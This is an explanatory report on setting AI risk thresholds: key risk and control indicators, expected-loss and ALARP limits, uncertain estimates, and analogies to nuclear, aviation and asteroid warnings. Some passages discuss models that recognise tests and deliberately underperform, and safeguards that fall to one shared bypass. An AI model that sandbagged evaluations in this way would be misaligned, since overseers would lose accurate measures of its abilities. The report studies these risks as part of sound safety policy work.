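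### From a risk tolerance to a pair of indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for making these links explicit. The procedure turns a risk tolerance into pairs of levels. Each pair has a level of a key risk indicator (KRI), such as a test score, and a minimum level of a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the KRI level, the safeguards must reach the KCI level.

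In a hypothetical example for the billion-dollar attack, the KRI is the model's score on 50 simulated break-ins to company networks. The KCI is the share of criminal groups that the safeguards would stop from getting the model's help, which the developer estimates by hiring hackers to try to get that help. The tolerance is the opening rule's limit, under which the model may add at most 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack.

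The risk model assumes that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. For each test score, experts estimate how much unrestricted use of the model would raise one group's chance of succeeding. At a score of 60%, they estimate 2 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model therefore adds about 20 × 2 = 40 in 10,000. To reduce this to 10, the safeguards have to stop three groups in four. The general formula is:

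minimum share stopped = 1 − (tolerance ÷ risk added without safeguards)

| Test score (KRI) | Added per group | Added by all 20 groups | Minimum share stopped (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 60% | 2 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 | 75% |
| 80% | 10 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 90% | 20 in 10,000 | 400 in 10,000 | 97.5% |

As the score rises from 60% to 90%, the share of groups that can be allowed to get through falls from a quarter to a fortieth. The developer also needs more evidence that the safeguards meet that limit. Even if every hired hacker fails, it takes 11 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 75% of attempts, and 119 to be equally confident that they stop at least 97.5%. The hackers also have to be as skilled and persistent as real criminals. One method of bypassing the safeguards, once shared online,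 could let all 20 groups through.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the best safeguards available stop 80% of the groups, a model that would add 50 in 10,000 without them is still within the tolerance, which corresponds to a score slightly above 60%. Campos and colleagues expect the highest acceptable score to be set this way in most cases, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and the model's ability is the main thing a developer can vary. If a model scores too high for the available safeguards to keep it within the tolerance, they want development to stop until the safeguards are good enough.

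One score may require several safeguards, because a filter on the model's answers does nothing against a gang that steals the model and runs it on its own computers. In a hypothetical example, Campos and colleagues pair a score of 60% on Cybench with a level of security against theft chosen to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

The pairs are only as accurate as the expert estimates behind them. If the experts in the invented example underestimated the added risk by a factor of 3, a model that scores 80% would add a risk of 30 in 10,000, even with safeguards that stop 95% of the groups. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI level keeps risk within the tolerance. But the experts make their estimates before anyone knows how the model will score, so it is harder to adjust the estimates to suit a launch.

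### How test scores mislead

Two models that each solve all 50 break-ins get the same score, even if one could also break into much better defended networks. Developers can reduce this problem by setting the highest trigger well below the top of the scale and preparing a harder test before models get there. If a model nears the top and no harder test exists, the rule should treat it as having passed every level. This will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it gives the developer a good reason to build a better test.

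A score can also be too low because the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can. Campos and colleagues want testers to try as hard as attackers would and to aim for an upper bound on the model's ability. They also want the tests repeated at fixed intervals, since new tools can make a finished model more capable. A safety margin can cover some of what the testers miss. If testers think better tools could add 20 percentage points to a model's score, a model that scores 60% should have the safeguards required at 80%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

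Margins are much less help against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A model capable of 90% could score 85% or 30%, and the testers would not know how much to add. Campos and colleagues argue that beyond a certain level of ability, a developer needs positive evidence that a model will not cause harm, for example from reverse-engineering its inner workings. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong guarantees of this kind for large language models. Until one exists, developers have to look for signs of hidden ability outside the tests, such as in the model's ordinary use.

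Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability leaves out the attackers and the defences. No test of the model could reveal that there are 20 groups in the example. If there were 40, a model with a score of 60% would add a risk of 80 in 10,000 without safeguards, and the safeguards would have to stop 87.5% of the groups instead of 75%. A rule based only on the score would still require 75%. Campos and colleagues therefore propose external KRIs, such as how much criminals use language models. Companies may not be able to measure these themselves, so Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI security institutes provide information about threats.

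Some changes are too gradual to set off an alarm, so a rule also needs fixed dates for recalibration. The Frontier Model Forum sees periodic reviews as a way to reflect changes both in risk and in how much risk society will tolerate. It would be safer to keep these two kinds of change separate. In the example, a reviewer who learns that there are now 40 groups should raise the required share to 87.5%. But if the company also doubles its tolerance to 20 in 10,000, the requirement returns to 75%. An outsider who sees only the score and the 75% cannot tell whether the company overlooked the new groups or decided to accept twice the risk. Publishing the tolerance and the assumed number of groups would show which it was.

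Using several indicators together helps if they fail for different reasons. If two tests each miss one dangerous model in five and their errors are independent, a rule that triggers when either test is positive misses only one in 25. The rule also raises more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags one safe model in ten, the rule flags almost one in five. And if a model deliberately underperforms on both tests, the second test adds nothing, so at least one indicator should come from another source, such as records of how people use the model.

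### Waiting for incidents

A rule can also respond to harm that has already happened instead of a forecast. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access after three attacks in which criminals used its model to cause more than $10 million in damage. The developer would not need to estimate how many criminal groups exist or how much the model helps them. Campos and colleagues suggest using incident-based triggers as a backup after release, in case the original risk model underestimated the risk.

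This works best for harms that start small. Caputo and colleagues expect cyberattacks to follow this pattern, because AI should be able to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before difficult flaws in strong ones. If one in 50 of the attacks that count towards the trigger causes a billion dollars in damage, there is about a 6% chance that the first three include at least one such attack. If investigators recognise the model's role in only half the cases, about six attacks happen by the time they have counted three, and the chance rises to about 11%. A rule that waits for three incidents would be close to useless for biological attacks. For a type of harm where every second incident is a catastrophe, the chance that the first three include at least one is 88%.

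The Frontier Model Forum notes that the extreme risks covered by company frameworks typically lack adequate warning signs before they fully materialise. Acting late also works only if the developer can still intervene. It can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

Near misses, such as an attack that the developer detected and blocked, come earlier and more often than successful attacks. They are also harder to interpret, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them. A rule that restricts access after a fixed number of near misses would therefore penalize better monitoring. It makes more sense for near misses to trigger an investigation. They can also improve the risk model, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

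All of this depends on people reporting incidents and tracing them to a model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely on voluntary participation and do not share a format. A low count in such a database could mean that few attacks happened or that few victims reported them.

### A combined rule and its upkeep

A combined rule starts with a published risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it, with companies setting it until regulators take over. Experts then build the risk model and derive the pairs of KRI and KCI levels before the final training run. The developer tests the model during training and may release it only once the safeguards reach the level required for its score, with a margin. A new risk estimate for the finished model does not determine whether it is released, but if the estimate exceeds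 the tolerance, the developer has to inform its board and run more tests. After release, the requirements can tighten if an external indicator or the number of incidents rises, even if the score has not changed.

The cost of this is hard to estimate, but SaferAI's work gives a rough idea. SaferAI spent $10,000 on the one scenario it studied with human experts. At that rate, covering all nine of its scenarios once a year would cost $90,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Finding the experts would be harder, since most of the specialists SaferAI approached did not take part. Nine scenarios of similar size would require 450 estimates from each expert every year.

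Ziosi and colleagues also describe realistic evaluations as slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants. Regulators would need staff who can check a company's risk model, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own estimates. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, which at least keeps it from delaying a release.

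If the only change since the last review is that there are now 40 groups instead of 20, the developer can update that number and recalculate the table in minutes. Replacing a test takes much more work, because a score of 60% on a harder test means something different and the experts have to estimate again how each score relates to harm. The faster models improve, the sooner each test becomes too easy and the more often the experts have to repeat that work.

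## At what probability should an action begin?

A developer can derive test scores and safeguard levels from a risk tolerance, but somebody has to choose the tolerance first. One way to choose it is to compare what each precaution costs with the loss it should prevent. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power mostly set fixed limits instead. For the same model, the two methods can lead to action at very different probabilities.

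### Weighing cost against loss

Let p be the probability that a model causes a loss L within a year if the developer releases it without precautions. This is a marginal risk, because precautions on one model can't remove a risk that exists without it. Action i costs C<sub>i</sub> over the year and removes a share r<sub>i</sub> of the risk. The expected total is the cost of the action plus the expected loss that remains:

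C<sub>i</sub> + (1 − r<sub>i</sub>) × p × L

A stricter action raises the first part of this sum and lowers the second. Moving to it is worthwhile when the extra cost is smaller than the extra loss it prevents:

C<sub>next</sub> − C<sub>i</sub> < (r<sub>next</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) × p × L

Dividing both sides by (r<sub>next</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) × L gives the probability above which the move pays:

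p > (C<sub>next</sub> − C<sub>i</sub>) ÷ ((r<sub>next</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) × L)

In an invented example, the loss is $10 billion, and the developer can monitor usage, restrict access to vetted users or withhold the model. Restricting access costs $40 million more than monitoring and removes a further 40% of the risk. It is therefore worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above $40 million ÷ (0.4 × $10 billion) = 1%. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

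| Action | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above | Expected total at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | | $200 million |
| Monitoring | $5 million | 20% | 0.25% | $165 million |
| Restricted access | $45 million | 60% | 1% | $125 million |
| Withholding | $445 million | 100% | 10% | $445 million |

At p = 2%, restricted access has the lowest total of cost and expected loss. Withholding the model would cost another $400 million and prevent only $80 million of expected loss.

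The developer has to compare each action with the next milder one, not with doing nothing. Withholding has a lower expected cost than doing nothing once p exceeds 4.45%. But at 5%, withholding costs $445 million, while restricted access has an expected total cost of $245 million.

The thresholds also have to rise from each action to the next. If restricted access cost $245 million, it would become better than monitoring at a probability of 6%, but withholding would become better than restricted access at 5%. Restricted access would then never be the best choice, and the developer should go straight from monitoring to withholding at 5.5%.

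The opening rule restricts access when the probability of an attack costing more than $1 billion reaches 0.1%. With the costs in the example and a loss of exactly $1 billion, restricting access would be worth its cost only above 10%. A threshold a hundred times lower makes sense if restrictions are much cheaper than in the example, if the typical loss is far above $1 billion, or if the rule is meant to protect something the formula leaves out.

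### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that p is known, but p can only be estimated. Even if the estimate were perfect, the thresholds would depend on what the analyst includes in the costs and the loss. The next table changes one assumption of the invented example at a time.

| Assumption | Monitor above | Restrict above | Withhold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25% | 1% | 10% |
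| The attack also kills 1,000 people, valued at $10 million each | 0.125% | 0.5% | 5% |
| The developer counts only the 5% of the damage it would have to pay | 5% | 20% | never |
| Withholding also costs users $1 billion in lost benefits | 0.25% | 1% | 35% |
| Half the attackers that each action stops switch to a rival's model | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

To include deaths, an analyst has to put a price on them. Koessler and colleagues say an acceptable level of risk is hard to choose partly because it requires judgements about the value of a life and the weight to give future generations. Pricing also obscures the difference between reversible harms, such as an unnecessary restriction that a developer can lift a month later, and irreversible ones, such as deaths.

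The problem is worst for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. If L is infinite, the formula implies withholding the model at any probability above zero. Nobody can show that the probability is exactly zero, so every model would be withheld.

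In the third row of the table, a developer that withholds a model loses the revenue, while most of the damage from an attack falls on others. If the developer counts only its own 5% share of the damage, its threshold for withholding rises to 200%, which no probability can reach. The formula therefore has to use the loss to everyone, even though the developer making the calculation has little reason to include other people's losses.

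Costs and benefits can be unfairly distributed even when the total counts everyone. A precaution might save a software company $50 million while leaving hospitals exposed to $40 million in losses from attacks. Some regulators therefore add limits for particular groups. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Users also lose something when a developer withholds a model. Maritime regulators have tried to measure this kind of loss by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Caputo and colleagues want to include benefits eventually, but recommend focusing on harm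 until the measurements improve. This is practical, but until then it understates the loss from withholding a model.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues take a stricter position in the Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only against lesser risks. But somebody still has to decide which risks are intolerable, and that is hard to do without considering what people would give up to avoid them.

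Rival models weaken every precaution, because some attackers will switch to them. With p = 15% and the figures in the last row, each of two developers would stop at restricted access, since withholding its own model would prevent too little harm. If both withheld their models, attackers couldn't switch from one to the other, and the combined savings would exceed the cost. Koessler and colleagues warn of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, believes the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so unilaterally.

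Finally, one action can reduce several risks. Suppose a model adds a 0.6% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack and a 0.6% chance of an equally costly biological attack. Neither risk alone justifies restricting access, but the two together do if the restriction reduces both. The developer should therefore add up the expected losses from the risks an action reduces before applying the formula.

The formula also doesn't limit the combined risk from all developers. Suppose twenty developers each monitor their model, and each is left with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. None of them would have reason to restrict access, but the chance of at least one such loss would be almost 10% a year.

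### Fixed limits and the band between them

Under the tolerability approach, a regulator sets an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a lower limit, below which no further reduction is necessary. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator typically meets this requirement when the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, the principle goes back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974.

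The word "grossly" favours safety because a developer may have to take a measure even if it costs more than the expected loss it prevents. In the invented example, suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% residual chance of the $10 billion loss, sets the lower limit at 0.01%, and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the expected loss prevented. For a model with p = 2%, monitoring leaves a risk of 1.6%, which is above the upper limit. Restricted access leaves 0.8%, which is between the two limits. Withholding the model would then cost five times the expected loss it prevents, so the developer may stop at restricted access.

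If p is 3%, restricted access reduces the probability only to 1.2%, which is still above the upper limit, so the developer has to withhold the model. The upper limit requires this for any p above 2.5%, whereas the expected-loss formula requires it only above 10%. The ALARP test also makes monitoring, the cheapest precaution, compulsory at about 0.08% instead of 0.25%.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity for frontier AI. ALARP can do so only if someone assigns the loss a finite value, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Critics also call ALARP vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

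Different industries set limits on different things. In UK nuclear power, the limits apply to the chance that a member of the public dies because of a plant in a given year. A chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, however many people are on board. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, the limit would allow one failure every 20 years.

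The UK figures are limits on individual risk, the yearly probability that one particular person dies. Societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an early theorist of acceptable risk, who observed that the two often conflict. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between many separate deaths and a single event that kills everyone. If each of the world's 8 billion people faced a yearly risk of one in a million, this could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies at once.

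Regulators therefore also use frequency-severity curves, which require an event to be rarer the more people it would kill. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the usual form, where F is the frequency of an event, N is the number of deaths, and k and α are constants:

F × N<sup>α</sup> ≤ k

If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch nuclear industry uses the stricter value, 2. Its limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

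Other regulators set different limits. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

Few regulators seem to have based their risk limits on a systematic analysis of costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied another industry or country, and some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. An existing limit is therefore evidence that a society has tolerated a certain level of risk, but not that the level was right.

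### Levels proposed for AI

Most numerical proposals for AI are either illustrations or limits on something other than the probability of harm. To show how to write a risk tolerance, Campos and colleagues use the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Caputo and colleagues illustrate their risk tiers by treating a 1% chance of serious harm as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. Neither group argues for these levels.

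Russell argues for a specific number in an interview republished as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he puts its acceptable chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples imply a current risk of about 1 in 1,000, which would fit a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century.

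A frequency-severity curve would be far stricter than Russell's already strict limit. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, even a curve with α = 1 would require extinction to be 8 million times less likely than the meltdown, or about 1 in 80 trillion a year. *The Alignment Trap* reaches the same result in general terms, with the acceptable probability approaching zero as the potential damage grows. No assessment could confirm a probability that small, so a limit at this level would amount to a ban.

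The heads of AI companies have mentioned much larger numbers, but as forecasts, not limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% to 25%, while continuing to develop the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The companies' continued development doesn't prove that their leaders find such a risk acceptable, since each may believe that a rival would build the same systems anyway, and it doesn't show how much risk society would tolerate.

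Companies that propose rules tend to quantify severity but not probability. Anthropic's draft for a US law would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The article gives no probability at which a risk becomes imminent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. It gives one framework only 8% for defining a risk tolerance, because the framework implies one through its capability thresholds instead of stating it.

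The Berkeley recommendations contain the most specific numbers, and these concern how much a model helps an attacker. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it meets any of three criteria at any relevant stage of an attack:

- It raises the attacker's probability of success, given an attempt, by at least 25 percentage points.
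- It raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert halfway to the level of a human expert, provided this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds high enough that developers would not be punished for detecting a small effect, but low enough to leave a margin before the effect becomes severe. The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used for gains in accuracy. The halfway mark leaves room below the expert level, where Anthropic drew its red line. They consider the margin especially important for models that anyone can download, since developers can't monitor or withdraw them. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds because evidence is scarce and waiting for better evidence could be dangerous.

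These are capability thresholds, and the risk they allow depends on how often people attempt an attack. If a model raises the chance that a complete attack succeeds by 25 percentage points, it adds about 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack when there is one attempt a decade, but only 0.25 when there is one a century. A 25-point gain at a single stage of an attack has a smaller effect. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, raising one stage to 75% increases the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 3% to just under 5%. The Berkeley report gives no definitive estimates of likelihood that would show which of these cases applies.

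Raman and colleagues also propose a threshold for models that might deceive their evaluators. Without strong evidence that a model is aligned, they would treat it as an intolerable risk if it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 60% suggests some ability to recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them. On a test with only 100 questions, though, a model that guesses has about a 3% chance of reaching 60%. Raman and colleagues call this threshold preliminary and are less confident in it, partly because a deceptive model could answer at random to hide what it knows.

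### Why industry limits do not transfer directly

Aviation risk limits apply per flight-hour, but AI has no equivalent unit. If a company's models answered a billion queries a day, and each query had a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the company should expect an average of one a day. A yearly limit for each model avoids this problem but allows more total risk whenever a company releases another model. It can also miss slow harms. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside a 12-month limit.

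A regulator can instead limit the total risk and then divide it among developers. The US aerospace industry used to limit the risk from each of three hazards in a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. It later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI regulator allowed a total yearly risk of 1% and divided it equally among twenty developers, each could add only about 0.05%. Each share would shrink whenever a new developer appeared, and a developer abroad might ignore its share.

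US nuclear risk limits also apply only within a set distance of a plant. The limit on individual risk covers people within one mile, and the limit on societal risk covers those within 50 miles. An attacker can use an AI model against a target anywhere in the world, so the exposed population has no such boundary.

Engineers can reach extremely low failure probabilities by combining independent safeguards. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 flight-hours and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A model's safeguards may not be independent, because a trick that defeats one may also defeat the others.

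The limits also reflect what a society gets in return for accepting the risk. When the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals, it compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. A general-purpose model has no single alternative to compare it with, because it does thousands of jobs that people would otherwise do in many different ways.

Even within AI, one probability threshold may not suit every harm. Participants at the Paris workshop on risk thresholds warned against applying the same standard to domains where the evidence differs, such as cybercrime and autonomous AI systems. NDTV reported that Russell has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

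Regulators can borrow the structure of the industry rules more easily than their numbers. For cybercrime with mainly financial losses, a regulator could use the expected-loss formula and add a ceiling on the total. For attacks that could kill thousands of people, a frequency-severity curve is a better starting point, but the regulator would have to defend its choice of curve, since existing ones differ by a factor of 100,000. For extinction, neither method gives a limit that anyone could check with current estimates.

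## What should a rule do when the estimate is uncertain or keeps changing?

For the hypothetical $10 billion attack, monitoring was worth its cost above a yearly probability of 0.25%, restricting access above 1%, and withholding the model above 10%. Suppose the developer's experts give a median of 0.5% and are 90% confident that the true figure is between 0.05% and 5%. The developer must choose one number from that range to apply the thresholds, and the action depends on which number it chooses.

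| Number compared with the thresholds | Value | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Monitoring |
| Mean | 1.3% | Restricted access |
| 95th percentile | 5% | Restricted access |
| 99th percentile | 13% | Withholding |

The figures assume a lognormal distribution. The 90% range extends by a factor of 10 either side of the median, so σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.4. The mean is e<sup>σ²/2</sup> ≈ 2.7 times the median, and the 99th percentile is e<sup>2.33σ</sup> ≈ 26 times the median.

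### Median, mean or upper bound

The median does not reflect how high the upper estimates are. If the experts raised their highest plausible value from 5% to 50%, the median could stay at 0.5%. This insensitivity is useful when one or two panel members give wild answers. A median rule is defensible for cheap actions that the developer can easily reverse, or when whoever set the threshold has already built in a safety margin.

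The mean is the right estimate to compare with the thresholds in the example, because expected loss is proportional to the probability, so only the average of the possible probabilities matters. With a mean of 1.33%, restricted access has an expected total of $98 million, compared with $112 million for monitoring. A developer that used the median would choose monitoring and be $13 million a year worse off on average.

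However, about 40% of that mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which is the part the experts know least about. If they had given a range of a factor of 3 either side of the same median, the mean would be about 0.6% and the developer would only monitor. With a factor of 27, the mean would be 3.7%. The specialists in SaferAI's cyber study were poor at judging their own uncertainty, so a rule based on the mean should specify how the experts state their ranges and how the analyst combines them. Otherwise the developer could avoid a restriction by asking for narrower ranges.

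An upper-bound rule makes sense when a regulator has set a fixed limit and wants to be confident that the developer stays below it, or when society could not recover from the loss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls for safety margins to allow for errors in both the risk estimate and the safeguards, and an upper bound is one way to provide them. An upper-bound rule also rewards research that reduces uncertainty. Narrowing the range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would cut the 99th percentile from 13% to 2.4%.

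An upper bound works badly with thresholds based on costs. In the example, the developer would withhold the model at a cost of $445 million because there is a 1.6% chance that the probability is above 10%. The choice between the 95th and 99th percentiles also determines whether users get the model, and nobody has data that far out in the distribution.

### False alarms, missed alarms and further evidence

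The true probability has only a 31% chance of being above 1%, so restricting access would probably be a false alarm, meaning an action that the developer would not have taken if it had known the truth. Restricting access is still the best choice because a missed alarm would cost more. Restricting access wastes $30 million compared with monitoring if the true probability is 0.25%, while failing to restrict it costs $160 million if the true probability is 5%. If these were the only two possibilities, restricting access would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the true probability is 5% was above 30 ÷ (30 + 160), or about 16%.

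Lowering a threshold causes fewer missed alarms but more false ones. Better evidence can reduce both. If a study could reveal the exact probability, the developer would choose the best action every time, and its expected total cost would fall from $98 million to $74 million. It should therefore pay up to $24 million for perfect information about the coming year, and less for a real study. A study like SaferAI's on ransomware, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000, would need to improve the decision only slightly to pay for itself.

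The developer should restrict access while it waits those eight weeks, because doing so instead of monitoring would cost about $6 million and prevent about $8 million in expected losses.

More evidence does not help a decision if no plausible result would change the action. It also comes too late if the developer has already published the model for download. A developer that dislikes a restriction can keep delaying it by asking for more studies. A rule that allows further research should therefore specify the study, its end date and the action that applies in the meantime.

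### When poor data make a risk look small

More uncertainty raised the mean and the upper bound in the example, but it can also lower a computed probability. Satellite operators found this when estimating the chance of a collision from tracking data. Past a certain point, worse data lower the computed probability, an effect known as probability dilution.

*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, uses two cars in a large car park to illustrate how a risk estimate can be low because information is poor. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident that they are not next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, but only because there are so many other places they could be. Better information might show that they are side by side.

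The effect is easiest to calculate when the best estimate is a direct hit. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of their relative position in each direction. The computed probability of collision is then:

P = 1 − e<sup>−R² ÷ (2S²)</sup>

| Position uncertainty (S) | Computed probability when R is 5 metres |
|---|---|
| 5 metres | 39% |
| 50 metres | 0.5% |
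| 170 metres | 0.043% |
| 500 metres | 0.005% |

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) tested a collision-probability threshold of 0.044% that NASA's collision-risk team had used to identify high-risk encounters. When the position uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the threshold catches about 91% of impending head-on collisions. At twenty times it catches 65%, and above about 34 times it catches none. Lowering the threshold only raises the level of uncertainty at which it stops catching collisions, and no single threshold catches the same share at every level of uncertainty.

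They trace the problem to the fact that the chances of a collision and a miss must add up to 100%, so an analyst with poor data who gives a collision a low probability automatically gives a miss a high one. They propose drawing a region around each satellite that very probably contains it, and treating a collision as plausible if the regions overlap. If operators manoeuvre whenever regions of four standard deviations overlap, the long-run collision rate stays below 0.23% per encounter, provided the tracking errors follow the assumed distribution. An overlap predicted several days ahead can also be a reason to collect more data before manoeuvring.

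Another proposal is to use the highest collision probability that any level of uncertainty would give. NASA's *Conjunction Risk Assessment* says this maximum is not sufficient on its own and considers the ordinary computed probability durable. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn of a related problem with adding up the probabilities from many encounters, because the total may not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

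When assessors build an AI risk estimate from several steps, uncertainty about each step can dilute the estimate. Suppose an attack requires a model to have five abilities, and an assessor without useful test results gives each a 50% chance. If the abilities are independent, the chance that the model has all five is about 3%. If good tests showed that it had all five, the figure would be close to 100%. The 3% estimate may be reasonable as a bet, because about one in 32 such models would have all five abilities. But a rule that restricts only models with estimates above 5% would miss that one model every time, and the developer could keep the estimate low by not testing.

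The satellite solution is harder to apply to AI because it relies on a known distribution of tracking errors, and nobody has an equivalent for tests of AI models. A rule for AI can still require a minimum amount of evidence before a low estimate counts as reassurance. In the example, the assessor would have to test each of the five abilities, and an estimate of 3% based on guesses would lead to more testing instead of a release.

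### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested a trigger rule because estimates of its chance of hitting Earth changed rapidly. Under the rule, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies around the world, issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the case for NASA from interviews and about 900 emails.

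| Date | Chance of impact on 22 December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05%, soon after discovery | A telescope in Chile found the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | above 1% | Three calculation centres agreed that it had crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issued its first official warning outside an exercise |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaked |
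| 20 February | below 1% | New observations brought the estimate down |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issued a closing notice |

The estimate rose and fell because the data improved, not because the astronomers had made a mistake. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that the estimate rose as a growing share of the asteroid's possible orbits led to an impact. If the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 100 Earths long, with Earth somewhere on the line, the chance of a hit would be 1%. If new observations shortened the line to 32 Earths and Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to about 3%. Once the line no longer included Earth, the chance would drop to almost zero. This is probability dilution in reverse, as better data first raise the estimate and then show whether the asteroid will hit.

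If the estimates are accurate, 99 out of 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss. A threshold this low is sensible because the action it triggers is modest. IAWN informs governments and coordinates observations. In its warning, IAWN also said that the asteroid had almost a 99% chance of missing, and that new data would arrive until early April 2025 and again from June 2028.

Planning a space mission to deflect an asteroid is much more expensive. A separate group of space agencies uses recommended thresholds for starting this work: an impact within 50 years, a probability above 1% and a size above 50 metres. 2024 YR4 appeared to meet all three, although its estimated size range of 40 to 90 metres extended below the threshold. (NASA later narrowed the range to 53 to 67 metres.) On 5 February, the group decided that it was premature to recommend missions and that it would reconsider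 by early May at the latest, when the asteroid would fade from view. This was a good decision because waiting three months would do little harm when the possible impact was almost eight years away, but the group could make it only because its thresholds were not binding.

The rule also made IAWN responsible for ending the alarm, by requiring it to issue another notice if the probability dropped back below 1% (IAWN, 2025). IAWN issued that notice four days after the drop, when the probability was far below the threshold and simulations suggested that it was unlikely to rise again.

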